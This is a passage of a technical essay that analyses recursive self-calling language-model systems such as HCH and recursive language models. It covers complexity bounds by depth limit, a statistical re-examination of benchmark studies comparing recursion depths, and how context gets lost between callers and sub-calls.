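Yang and colleagues instead limit each node's active context, the text that one model instance can see at a given step, to at most S tokens. This limit includes whatever part of the original question the instance sees, and they assume that S is at least the question's length. They don't limit the total number of tokens in a run. Their instances are idealised transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with a fixed size and exact arithmetic. Below, O(S) means at most a constant multiple of S.

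- Without any calls, a context can only grow, so it is full after S tokens. It can do about S steps of computation, and no more than roughly S².
- With constant depth, contexts of length O(S) can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve with S units of memory, however long it takes. Theorists call this class SPACE(S).
- With unlimited depth, they can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in 2^O(S) steps. This is the result that uses questions about single cells.

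Yang and colleagues also prove that no system can do better than this with contexts of that length. Their proof covers programs that control several models and tools in complicated ways, provided the models and tools aren't too powerful. For constant depth, the limit holds for the same reason as in the HCH tree. A computer that works through one branch at a time only has to remember a constant number of contexts, which takes O(S) memory.

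Yang and other colleagues showed in earlier work that a program can solve everything in SPACE(S) without any sub-calls, by having the model summarise its own notes. Whenever the context is nearly full, the model writes a short summary, the program deletes everything else, and the model carries on. The new upper bound means that no system of constant depth can solve more than this, whether it has one level or a hundred.

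If S is polynomial in n, constant depth gives PSPACE and unlimited depth gives EXP, which theorists believe is larger, though nobody has proved it. Yang and colleagues say little about the depths in between, but the same memory argument covers them. Simulating a system with at most D contexts of length S on its stack takes about D × S units of memory. If D and S are both polynomial, so is their product, and the system stays within PSPACE. More levels do give the system more memory, but to leave PSPACE the depth has to grow faster than any polynomial.

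### Why constant depth gives two different answers

A tree of constant depth can't get beyond P if its nodes run in polynomial time, but Yang and colleagues' systems reach PSPACE at constant depth because their contexts limit how much text is visible at once but not the total running time. Their proof relies on tail calls, in which a context finishes by passing its notes to a fresh context. The old context can be discarded because all it would do is pass on the answer, and the fresh context can later make a tail call of its own. A run can therefore go through exponentially many contexts while only a few exist at a time.

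Without tail calls, constant depth would give P here too, because every caller would have to stay on the stack until its call returned. A context can only grow, so one of length S has room for at most S calls. D levels would therefore contain at most about S^D contexts, which is polynomial when D is constant.

In Hubinger's proof that weak HCH reaches PSPACE, which came before the one for EXP, the copies also pass notes to each other. Each copy receives the whole tape, carries out one step of the machine, and sends the updated tape to the next copy. The tape fits in a message because a machine that solves a PSPACE problem uses only polynomial memory. The line may contain exponentially many copies, but none of them splits the problem, and each one repeats the answer it gets back. This is close to the method Ought calls iteration, where each worker leaves notes for the next. Reaching PSPACE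 is therefore weak evidence that splitting up problems is useful. Reaching EXP requires branching, because no copy can hold the whole tape.

| Depth limit | Nodes with polynomial time | Contexts of polynomial length with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | P | P |
| Constant | P | PSPACE |
| Polynomial in the length of the question | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| None | EXP | EXP |

Most real systems are closer to the middle column, because, like the RLM code, they limit the number of turns a model can take.

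### Problems with applying the theory

These results describe what happens as questions get arbitrarily long, so they don't settle whether depth 2 beats depth 1 on any particular prompt. The complexity classes also don't match human abilities well. Most people could work out the three-variable formula by hand, even though quantified formulas are among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Sorting is an easy problem in P, but nobody could sort a trillion numbers by hand.

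The proofs also require nodes that never make mistakes, and in a tree with 10^30 nodes, even very reliable ones have many chances to make one.

The tree also needs a good way to split the problem. Simulating a machine step by step works if Hugh already knows which machine solves the problem, but then the tree does the labour and adds no new ideas. Nobody expects people in HCH to work like this. However, the tree can sometimes make up for missing ideas by brute force. Suppose Hugh wants to prove a theorem and can recognise a valid proof. He can ask whether any proof of at most 1,000 characters starts with "a", whether any starts with "b", and so on. Each copy tries every possible next character in the same way, and the copies at the bottom check complete proofs. With a depth of 1,000, the tree will find such a proof if one exists, even if no copy has any idea how to prove the theorem.

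Brute force of this kind makes the number of nodes enormous, and simulating a machine can be just as wasteful. In Yang and colleagues' construction, finding the machine's state after a given step requires its state and the symbol under its head one step earlier. Finding that symbol requires the head's position, which depends on the state and symbol one step before that. The number of calls at least doubles with each step, so simulating 100 steps takes more than 10^30 calls. These calls contain fewer than 5,500 different questions, so a table of earlier answers would remove nearly all of the work. Yang and colleagues mention this remedy, but their basic model doesn't include one. With constant depth, the number of tokens is proportional to the number of steps the machine takes. Deep recursion therefore uses less context but many more tokens.

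Direct recursion can take an impractical number of calls even on small problems. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), an early experiment on iterated amplification, describes rules for splitting up five toy tasks. Running the rules directly as a recursive program was inefficient for all five. One task was to find the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links. A memory-saving way to split a problem like this is to ask whether there is a route of at most 64 links, then try every point as the halfway mark and ask about both halves. Each question leads to 128 sub-questions, so after six levels, when the questions are about single links, there are about 4.4 trillion of them. An ordinary search has to visit each of the 64 points only once.

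Iterated amplification is meant to avoid building the tree. It instead trains a model on the answers, and the model does a similar job to the table. But each round adds at most one level, so the formula with 100 variables would take at least 100 rounds, and following a machine for a million steps as described above would take a million. Training can also store only so much, because the model has to answer directly and fairly quickly after each round. If P and PSPACE are different, no fixed model that answers in polynomial time can be right about every quantified formula, so past some size distillation has to lose some of the answers.

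Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude that a weak judge need not limit what a system can learn, so the limits would come from the model's capacity and how well people can train it. HCH's position is similar, since the theorems describe the answers a perfectly trained system would give and Hubinger's definition covers only models that have reached the optimum of their training. An argument that such a model is trustworthy doesn't automatically apply to one that falls short of that optimum.

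Recursion doesn't help a node that has to read a long input. S includes the text that a context must read, so if the answer depends on one sentence hidden in a million tokens, either some context has to read those tokens or the system needs another way to find the sentence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their theory is about long reasoning, whereas Zhang and colleagues' work on RLMs is about long inputs. An RLM can search the stored prompt with code, even at depth 0.

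## Experiments that raise the depth limit

Complexity theory leaves open whether a second level of sub-calls helps on the prompts people actually use, so researchers have raised the limit and compared scores. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reported in March that going from one level to two made two language models perform worse. In a May revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues gave scores for limits from 0 to 3. Some scores rose with depth, some fell and some hardly changed. Both studies used RLMs, but OOLONG is the only benchmark on which both compared depth limits.

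### What the benchmarks ask

The simplest task is needle retrieval, in which the model has to find one phrase or number hidden in a long, unrelated text. The needle stays the same size however long the text is. Both studies use a version called S-NIAH, for "single needle in a haystack".

OOLONG is much harder. Both studies use a part of it that consists of a long list of trivia questions, one per line, each with a date and a user number. Every question belongs to one of six categories, such as "location" or "abbreviation", but the list doesn't show which. The model might have to determine whether "entity" is more or less common than "abbreviation". To do this, it has to read nearly every line and categorize the question, because a keyword search wouldn't reveal the category. The work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the list.

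Zhang and colleagues ran their depth comparison on OOLONG and three other tasks:

- OOLONG-Pairs uses the same kind of list but asks for every pair of users who meet some condition, for example that both asked at least one question about a location or an abbreviation. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users. The score is F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are right with the share of right pairs that the model listed.
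- BrowseComp-Plus gives the model 1,000 documents and a question that it can answer only by combining several of them. The question about the beauty pageant comes from this benchmark.
- CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about a repository of computer code.

### One level against two

Wang tested two open models built for reasoning and tool use, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Each model did needle retrieval and OOLONG on its own, as an RLM with a depth limit of 1, and as an RLM with a depth limit of 2. Wang used the first 20 needle questions and the first 20 OOLONG questions with prompts of 1,024 to 65,536 tokens, and ran each condition once because the deeper runs were slow and expensive.

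| Model and task | Plain model | Depth limit 1 | Depth limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, needle retrieval | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, needle retrieval | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink" and writes that a limit of 2 lowered scores in every condition, but Kimi K2 scored 90% on needle retrieval at both limits. In the other three rows, the score fell by 15, 8.4 and 5 points. With 20 questions worth 5 points each, these drops amount to three questions, less than two, and one.

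DeepSeek missed three of 20 needle questions at limit 1 and six of 20 at limit 2. If the limit made no difference, chance would split the nine misses at least this unevenly about 45% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.45). So the drop from 85% to 70% is weak evidence that the second level hurt accuracy.

The drop from 100% to 70% is harder to put down to luck. All six misses are in the same set of 20, and the chance of that for a given set is

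20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36 × 15/35 ≈ 0.010.

Counting the equally likely case in which all the misses fall in the other set gives p ≈ 0.02. Wang cites this comparison when arguing that the effects are large enough to trust without a significance test. But it compares an RLM at limit 2 with a plain model that makes no calls and has no Python session. The result suggests that DeepSeek did better without the RLM on this task, and it provides little evidence about the effect of going from one level to two.

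Fisher's test treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although Wang asked the same 20 questions every time. A paired test, which uses only the questions whose result changed, gives p ≈ 0.03 for the drop from 100% to 70%. For the drop from 85% to 70%, p is at least 0.25, and it equals 0.25 only if DeepSeek missed the same three questions at both limits and three more at limit 2.

The OOLONG drops are even weaker evidence. OOLONG gives partial credit, so the scores have to be rounded to whole questions for Fisher's test. DeepSeek then drops from eight right to seven and Kimi K2 from twelve to eleven, with p = 1 in both cases. All four rows together total about 55 points out of 80 at limit 1 and 50 out of 80 at limit 2 (p ≈ 0.5). Pooling two models and two tasks is crude, but the pooled result doesn't support the claim either.

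Three drops and no gains are what we would expect if the second level did some harm, but the experiment is too small to tell. If the true scores were 85% and 70%, a study would need roughly 120 questions at each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that treats the two sets as separate.

### DeepSeek's score of zero

The largest change in Wang's results is on OOLONG, where DeepSeek scored 0% alone and 42.1% at depth limit 1. Wang presents this as the main success of shallow recursion. However, an appendix describes an early run in which plain DeepSeek scored 0 out of 20 on OOLONG. Wang looked at the answers and found that they were correct but written as long explanations instead of in the short fixed form that the benchmark requires, such as "Answer: 5".

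This is very probably the baseline in the results, because the model, task, number of questions and score are all the same. The fix listed in the appendix was only to confirm that the scoring code matched the official version, and the appendix doesn't mention a new run with better instructions. Wang blames the failure on "recursive abstraction", which can't be right for a plain model that made no calls.

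The scoring rules also make a true zero unlikely. Many OOLONG questions ask whether one category is more common than another, less common or equally common, and someone guessing would get about a third of them right. Wrong numerical answers can also earn partial credit. Wang gives the score as 1 − 0.75 × the size of the error, with a minimum of zero, so an answer that is off by one gets 0.25 and anything further off gets nothing. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), which also tests on OOLONG, gives the score as 0.75 to the power of the error, so an answer off by one gets 0.75 and an answer off by three gets 0.42.

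Wang's scores fit the second rule. A score of 42.1% on 20 questions is 8.42 points, which is impossible under the first rule because whole-number errors can only give totals in steps of 0.25. Under the second rule, eight right answers and one off by three give 8.42. Kimi K2's 86.6% is 17.32 points, which is 17 right answers and one off by four. Wang therefore seems to have used the usual scoring but described it wrongly, so the scores are at least comparable with other people's.

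If plain DeepSeek had usually found the right answer, a fair baseline could be well above 42.1%. In that case an RLM would have done worse than the plain model in all four rows, at both depth limits. Wang's results would then be stronger evidence against self-calling in general, but no better evidence about the effect of depth.

Answer format also affects the RLM rows. At first, every Kimi K2 run as an RLM failed because the RLM code couldn't find the answer among the model's reasoning notes, so Wang changed the code to remove the notes. Even then, Kimi K2 often returned a line of Python instead of an answer. Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble and say their method of distinguishing final answers from intermediate thoughts is brittle. A lower score at limit 2 may therefore partly reflect correct answers returned in the wrong format.

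### Limits from 0 to 3

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder at four depth limits on four tasks. The table shows all the scores and an average that weights the tasks equally. The researchers don't state the number of CodeQA questions, but every CodeQA score is a multiple of 2, which fits a set of 50.

| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
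| Number of questions | Probably 50 | 150 | 50 | 20 | |
| Prompt length (tokens) | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 | |
| **GPT-5**, plain model | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 | 17.0 |
| Limit 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 56.5 |
| Limit 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 66.8 |
| Limit 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Limit 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 71.0 |
| **Qwen3-Coder**, plain model | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
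| Limit 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 | 43.2 |
| Limit 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 | 43.0 |
| Limit 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 41.8 |
| Limit 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 | 41.5 |

The plain models score zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit in their context windows. The biggest improvement for both models comes from the Python session, which they already have at a depth limit of 0.

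GPT-5's average rises by 10.3 points when it can make sub-calls, by another 3.2 when those sub-calls can make their own, and by another 1.0 with a third level. Almost all of the gain beyond limit 1 comes from OOLONG-Pairs. Without that task, the averages at limits 1, 2 and 3 are 69.8, 71.5 and 69.3. BrowseComp-Plus has little room for improvement at 92%, and the difference between 91.3% and 92.0% is one question in 150. On OOLONG, the gain from limit 1 to limit 2 is half a point, equivalent to a quarter of a question. The paper's text and table also differ by half a point on GPT-5's OOLONG score at limit 1. The text reports a 28.4% improvement over the plain model, which implies a score of 56.5, but the table lists 56.0.

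OOLONG-Pairs is therefore the main evidence that deeper recursion helps GPT-5. Scores rise at every step, from 43.9 to 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0, which is more convincing than a single jump. But there are only 20 questions. If each answer were scored as simply right or wrong, the rise from 58.0 to 76.0 would correspond to going from about 12 right answers to 15, with p ≈ 0.5. F1 gives partial credit, which makes averages less noisy, so this p-value probably understates the evidence. Settling this would require the scores on each question or, better, a few hundred new questions.

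Qwen3-Coder's average falls by only 1.5 points between limits 1 and 3 because a large gain on BrowseComp-Plus offsets a large loss on OOLONG. On BrowseComp-Plus, it goes from 67 right answers out of 150 at limit 1 to 102 at limit 2 (p ≈ 0.0001 by Fisher's test), the most statistically secure effect of depth in either study. On OOLONG, its score falls from 48.0 to 26.0 between the same limits, which is like going from 24 right answers out of 50 to 13 (p ≈ 0.04). At limit 3 the score recovers to 32.0, which is not significantly different from limit 1 (p ≈ 0.15).

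Its CodeQA scores fall steadily, from 66.0 with no sub-calls to 44.0 at limit 3. If there were 50 questions, that is 33 right answers against 22, with p just under 0.05. With this many pairs of scores to compare, one or two should look significant by chance, so only the BrowseComp-Plus gain is reliable.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses to syntax errors, which probably explain some of the drop on OOLONG because they spread once sub-calls have to write code. But the same model's score rose by 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus, where it wrote code in the same kind of sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues also counted the errors only in runs at limit 1, where no sub-call writes code. So syntax errors can't fully explain the losses, and the effect of depth must also depend on the task.

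### Does the second level do the work?

A depth limit of 2 or more gives the nodes below the root a Python session and also changes the root's instructions to include a new worked example. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5's score on OOLONG depends a lot on the worked examples in its instructions, and that even examples unrelated to the task helped. So a score could change at limit 2 even if the model never used the extra level.

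The step from limit 2 to limit 3 is a cleaner comparison, because the root's instructions are the same and the nodes just below it have a Python session in both cases. Qwen3-Coder's two big changes are much smaller at this step. BrowseComp-Plus moves by 0.7 points, compared with 23.3 at the previous step, and OOLONG moves by 6.0 points in the opposite direction from its earlier 22.0-point change. This could be because the new instructions or Python sessions caused most of the change at limit 2, or because the model rarely went deeper than two levels.

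By contrast, GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rises by 7.5 points when the depth limit goes from 1 to 2, and by another 10.5 when it goes from 2 to 3. The second gain has fewer possible explanations other than the extra level. But with only 20 questions, these results are better grounds for repeating the experiment than for drawing conclusions.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies compared depth limits on OOLONG, and their results there differ less than their conclusions suggest. From limit 1 to limit 2, DeepSeek loses 8.4 points, Kimi K2 loses 5.0, Qwen3-Coder loses 22.0 and GPT-5 gains 0.5. No model clearly improves, and Qwen3-Coder gets clearly worse. The gains from depth that Zhang and colleagues report come from BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG-Pairs, which Wang didn't test. Zhang and colleagues give no needle-retrieval scores above limit 1.

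The experiments also differed in prompt length. Wang's OOLONG prompts had at most 65,536 tokens, while those in the depth comparison by Zhang and colleagues had 131,000. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when it read Wang's prompts whole, but 60.0% at limit 1. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), which tested RLMs on prompts of a few thousand to millions of tokens, found a similar pattern, with RLMs often doing worse than the plain model on prompts under 131,000 tokens. The pattern is not universal, because Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better as an RLM at every length they tried above about 16,000 tokens. Still, a model that already does well alone has little to gain from the first level, and it would be surprising if a second level then helped.

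The models and their instructions differ too. In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls. Wang mentions no helper model for DeepSeek or Kimi K2, which suggests that each called itself. Zhang and colleagues added their warning about sub-calls because the instructions they wrote for GPT-5 worked badly with Qwen3-Coder. Wang describes no such adjustment for DeepSeek or Kimi K2, and doesn't say how the instructions changed at a depth limit of 2. If the two models received instructions written for GPT-5, some of their losses may come from a poor fit with those instructions, and a few added sentences might fix that.

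Taking the first 20 questions of each set also risks an unrepresentative sample if the questions are in some order, for instance by length. Random sampling would avoid this risk.

### A test with full agents at every level

In *When to Use Subagents* (September 2026), Yuan, Wu and colleagues varied the depth limit in a different kind of system. Their program, SAIGE, runs a coding agent that starts a sub-agent only where it predicts that the next part of the work depends on what came before through a single link. The agent then waits for the sub-agent to finish. All the agents run on Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and the depth experiment used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model.

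A sub-agent in SAIGE is an agent with its own tools even at limit 1, so raising the limit to 2 adds only the ability to delegate further. This avoids one problem with the RLM comparisons and comes close to the cleaner test they lack.

Yuan and colleagues tried depth limits of 1, 2 and 3 on two benchmarks, and capped the total number of agents in a run, including the top one, at between two and six. Deep Research Bench II asks for research reports and scores each by the share of an expert checklist it satisfies. AgentIF-OneDay tests everyday office-style requests and also uses checklists for scoring.

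| Most agents allowed | Deep Research, limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 | AgentIF-OneDay, limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.18 | – | – | 62.46 | – | – |
| 3 | 54.95 | 54.12 | – | 69.27 | 67.85 | – |
| 4 | 55.23 | 54.88 | 52.21 | 71.80 | 66.39 | 63.17 |
| 5 | 52.94 | 52.07 | 50.89 | 67.32 | 58.33 | 58.76 |
| 6 | 53.74 | 48.94 | 49.07 | 64.02 | 60.16 | 56.75 |

A single agent working alone scored 51.49 on Deep Research Bench II and 53.57 on AgentIF-OneDay.

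Raising the limit from 1 to 2 lowered the score in all eight comparisons. Raising it from 2 to 3 lowered the score in four out of six, and the two increases were both under half a point. Some of the drops are tiny, such as 55.23 to 54.88, but those on AgentIF-OneDay reach nine points. The eight comparisons use the same model and the same two sets of tasks, so they are not independent. They are still more consistent than anything in Wang's results, and they point the same way. Yuan and colleagues conclude that extra agents and levels add coordination without adding much problem-solving ability.

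The cap on agents limits what we can conclude about deep trees from this experiment. Four agents can reach depth 3 only in a single chain, where each agent but the last starts one sub-agent. Each agent placed deeper leaves one fewer to work directly for the top agent, so a higher depth limit lets the system trade width for depth without making the tree bigger. In HCH, each further level makes the tree larger, and the claims about HCH's power rely on that growth. The experiment shows that deeper delegation is a poor use of a small, fixed team, but it didn't test a second level in which each sub-agent could start four more of its own.

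Yuan and colleagues also chose four agents and a limit of 1 as their default settings after pilot experiments, which slightly favours that combination. But a limit of 1 performs best with every other number of agents too, so this choice can't explain the pattern.

### Training models to recurse

All of the models above were trained for other purposes and were instructed how to make sub-calls. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to make them through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The system is much like an RLM, in that an agent writes Python code and can start new copies of itself. Gandhi and colleagues report positive results at depths greater than one, and cite Wang as evidence that earlier work had not achieved this.

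The same model handles every node of the tree, as in HCH, and training rewards each node separately. A node's reward is

its own success + λ × the share of its immediate sub-calls that succeeded,

where λ sets how much good delegation counts. Using the share of successes instead of their number means that an agent can't earn more by simply starting more sub-agents. The method also gives each level of the tree the same total weight, because otherwise the many nodes near the bottom would dominate the training.

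One of Gandhi and colleagues' tests is a crafting game in which the agent has to make a target item from ingredients, some of which it must first make from other ingredients. They trained a small, four-billion-parameter model on items that take four to six layers of crafting, then tested it on items that take seven to nine. They allowed a recursion depth of up to 6 in training and 12 in testing, and the trained agents delegated up to ten levels deep. In one version, each agent could see only 8,000 tokens, so it had to delegate to finish a long job.

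OOLONG-Real is a benchmark in which the model has to gather information from long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. For this benchmark, the researchers set the depth limit to 2, counting the root as level 0. No program could check the sub-agents' answers exactly, so another language model judged them. The researchers trained on transcripts of up to about 60,000 tokens and tested on transcripts of up to 220,000.

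These results are good evidence that a trained model can use deep recursion, but they don't measure how much each level helps. Gandhi and colleagues compare recursive agents with agents that work alone, not with agents at a depth limit of 1. The first level of sub-calls could therefore explain why a recursive agent beats a lone one, even on a run that went much deeper. The right way to split a problem is also obvious in the crafting game, where each missing ingredient is a smaller task of the same kind, and in the logic puzzles that Yang and colleagues used. Comparing depth limits of 1, 2 and 3 after the same training would be much more informative, because it would separate the effect of the model's lack of practice from any harm done by the extra level itself.

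### How deep models go without a limit

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes a self-calling system called DOLORES and measures the depth it reached in 14,148 runs with several models. The average maximum depth was 2.9. Only 12 runs went beyond depth 10, and all 12 finished. Runs with Qwen3-32B never went deeper than 7.

These runs don't compare scores at different depths, but they help interpret the experiments that do. If other systems behave similarly, a limit of 1 stops many runs from going as deep as the model would choose, while raising the limit from 3 to 4 affects far fewer. Going deeper isn't necessarily a good choice, though, since Qwen3-Coder did worse on OOLONG when it had access to more levels.

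## Context lost between a caller and its sub-calls

At depth 1, the root writes every question, and it has the user's request in its context. At depth 2, nodes that never received the request write some of the questions. If the root leaves a detail out of a sub-call, no node further down that branch can pass it on.

The node that makes a sub-call is the parent, and the node that answers it is the child. In the recursive model of Yang and colleagues, the child receives only the parent's question, and the parent gets back only the child's answer. In the basic version, the program also removes the question from the parent's context, leaving only the parent's earlier notes followed by the answer.

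Each call has its own isolated context by design, because this keeps every context short. Yang and colleagues trained small models to determine who wins from given positions on a 4×4 Go board. A model that wrote its whole search into one sequence needed up to 16,356 tokens in context at once, while the recursive model never needed more than 54. But the caller has to choose what information to pass to a sub-call before anyone has done the sub-call's work.

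### One constraint through three levels

Suppose a user asks a self-calling system to find a hotel near a conference centre for 12 to 14 May, for under €150 a night, and mentions that his father is coming and uses a wheelchair. The run might go like this:

| Node | Question it receives | What it learns | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The user's full request | The child's answer | Book Hotel A. |
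| Child | Which hotel near the conference centre is the best value under €150 a night, 12 to 14 May? | The grandchild's answer | Hotel A, at €120 |
| Grandchild | Which hotels near the conference centre have rooms under €150 a night, 12 to 14 May? | Hotel A has rooms at €120, but its lift is out of order until June. Hotel B has rooms at €145. | Hotel A, €120; Hotel B, €145 |

The root asks the child only about price and location, so the child never learns about the wheelchair and can't mention it to the grandchild. The grandchild reads about the lift but reasonably leaves it out, because it was asked only which hotels have rooms. When the answer reaches the root, the root knows about the wheelchair but not the lift, so no node ever has both facts.

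The constraint can lose important detail even when each call passes it on. The root might write "my father uses a wheelchair", and the child might shorten this to "accessible". The grandchild could then return a hotel that has an accessible bathroom but six steps at the front door.

Each level of recursion adds another chance to lose context. If every hand-off had a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, independently of the others, the detail would survive two hand-offs about 90% of the time and ten about 60% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because real hand-offs are not independent and a striking detail is more likely to survive than a dull one.

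A child that notices missing context could also ask for it. In weak HCH, it can only do this by returning a question instead of an answer, and the parent then has to start a new copy with a fuller question. Strong HCH makes this much easier because parent and child can keep talking.

### DeepSeek and the magic numbers

One of Wang's transcripts contains an answer unrelated to the text the model was supposed to read. The task was needle retrieval, with an arbitrary "magic number" as the needle. With a depth limit of 2, DeepSeek received the question "What are all the special magic numbers for unknown mentioned in the provided text?" After 260 seconds it returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, the numbers of protons or neutrons that make atomic nuclei unusually stable.

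Wang concludes that deep recursion made the model abandon the text and fall back on facts from its training. The transcript shows that an RLM can return a fluent answer that ignores its prompt. It is also consistent with lost context. A node that received the question without the text would have only its training to go on, and without the document, the obvious meaning of "magic numbers" is the one from nuclear physics.

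Wang's example doesn't establish the cause, because Wang prints only the question and the final answer. These don't show whether the run made sub-calls or what text any sub-calls received. The same thing could happen without any sub-calls, since the context of an RLM's root contains only the parts of the stored text that its code prints.

The wording of the question suggests another explanation. "For unknown" looks like a blank that a script should have filled in with the text's name for the number. DeepSeek's answer repeats the word, so it did reach the model. Code that searched the document for "unknown" would probably have found nothing, and a model may well guess when its search fails. A plain model with the whole document in its window could still spot the sentence about magic numbers, which would fit plain DeepSeek's perfect score on this task.

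Wang says that this kind of failure happened "occasionally" at limit 2, but doesn't give a count or the answer to the same question at limit 1. Repeating the run with the RLM code's logger on could show which node lost the text, if any did.

### Two ways to put context back

Yang and colleagues departed from their basic rule in two ways when they built the system that solves logic puzzles by trying values for one variable at a time.

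The first change gives every call the root problem, so each context opens with brief instructions, then the original puzzle, then the current task. The second change is that when a child call returns, the program adds both the sub-question and its answer to the parent's context, in the form "[task]. The answer is: [result]." Without the sub-question, the parent might receive only "No", and it would have no basis for trying the opposite value unless its earlier notes recorded which value it had just tried.

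Both changes use up active context, in different ways. Repeating a 1,500-token root problem adds 1,500 tokens to every context below the root, so a child with a 300-token task starts with 1,800. The addition is the same at depth 15 as at depth 1, because each context holds one copy. But no context can then be shorter than the root problem, which is why Yang and colleagues count the repeated text in their measure of active context.

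Repeating the whole prompt in every sub-call takes few tokens for a logic puzzle but is impossible for an RLM whose prompt holds 8.3 million tokens of documents. There, the system could repeat only the user's question, which is usually a sentence or two. This is harder when the constraints themselves are long, such as when a request comes with a contract.

Keeping the sub-questions takes more context as a node makes more sub-calls. A node in the puzzle system makes at most two, so it keeps at most two questions. Qwen3-Coder wrote a function to classify 3,182 trivia questions with one sub-call each. At 30 tokens per question, keeping them all would have taken about 95,000 tokens, a third of GPT-5's context window. An RLM can avoid most of this context use because the questions stay in the Python session as variables, and only the code that wrote them goes into the root's history.

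In the hotel example, repeating the user's request would let the grandchild know about the wheelchair when it reads about the lift. It wouldn't help with information found during the run, such as another child's discovery that the conference had moved across town. Keeping the sub-question would let the root see that it had asked about value but not access. That might prompt a second look, but it wouldn't recover the information about the lift, which the grandchild left out of its answer. To preserve details like that, children have to return longer answers, which take up active context in every parent that receives them.

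Yang and colleagues trained their model with both changes, so the puzzle accuracy they report doesn't measure how much each change contributes.

### When hiding context helps

Giving every node more context can also do harm. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, found that models coped better with problems longer than those in their training when they could not see the surrounding calculation. (Their title refers to the recursive model with isolated contexts, not to the RLMs of Zhang and colleagues.)

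They trained two copies of a small network, with about 10.65 million parameters, to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1). All arithmetic keeps only the last digit, so doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Some of the functions call themselves, so a short expression can unfold into a long calculation.

Both copies learned from the same expressions. One processed each calculation as a single sequence with all the earlier steps in its context, as in ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The other had only the current sub-expression in its context, along with any answers its own sub-calls had returned.

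When the test expressions resembled the training ones, there was little to choose between them. The model with isolated contexts needed fewer examples to do well, but the other caught up once it had enough. Yang and colleagues then trained both on calculations of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones:

| Length of the calculation, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Isolated contexts, % right | Whole calculation visible, % right |
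|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (within the training range) | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| More than 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Beyond twice the training length, the model that was given the full context did about as well as guessing a digit. Part of the other model's drop in the last row came from individual contexts longer than any in its training data. It scored 85.0% on the expressions without such contexts.

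The researchers also trained both models on calculations with up to ten nested contexts, counting the root, and tested them on deeper ones. The isolated model's accuracy stayed high, while the other model's fell steadily.

Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a model that sees the whole calculation can learn a shortcut that happens to work on the training examples. To test this, they planted shortcuts. In one case the expression was add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z was itself a long sub-expression with value z. In training, they chose Y so that the final answer always equalled z. For example, if z is 3, squaring it twice gives 1, so they set Y to 2 and the answer is 3. A model that can see the 3 earlier in the calculation only has to copy it. In the test, they changed Y. With Y set to 5, the right answer is 6, but a model that copies still answers 3.

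The model that saw everything gave the copied value on 92.7% of the test expressions and the right answer on 7.0%. The isolated model was right on 87.3%. Its root context received only the 1. Since 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 when squared twice, the model could not recover z and had to learn to add.

They built six traps like this and tested each on 300 expressions. On expressions like those in training, both models scored above 90% in all six cases. On expressions where the shortcut no longer worked, the isolated model scored between 86.0% and 99.7%, while the model with the full view scored between 0.3% and 14.7%. Between 69.7% and 99.3% of the full-view model's answers matched the planted shortcut.

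They also prove a general version. Suppose a learner always adopts the shortest rule that fits its examples, and some rule that uses the surrounding text is shorter than any rule that uses only the sub-problem. The learner will then get some sub-problem wrong when it appears on its own, even though it answered the same sub-problem correctly inside a longer training example.

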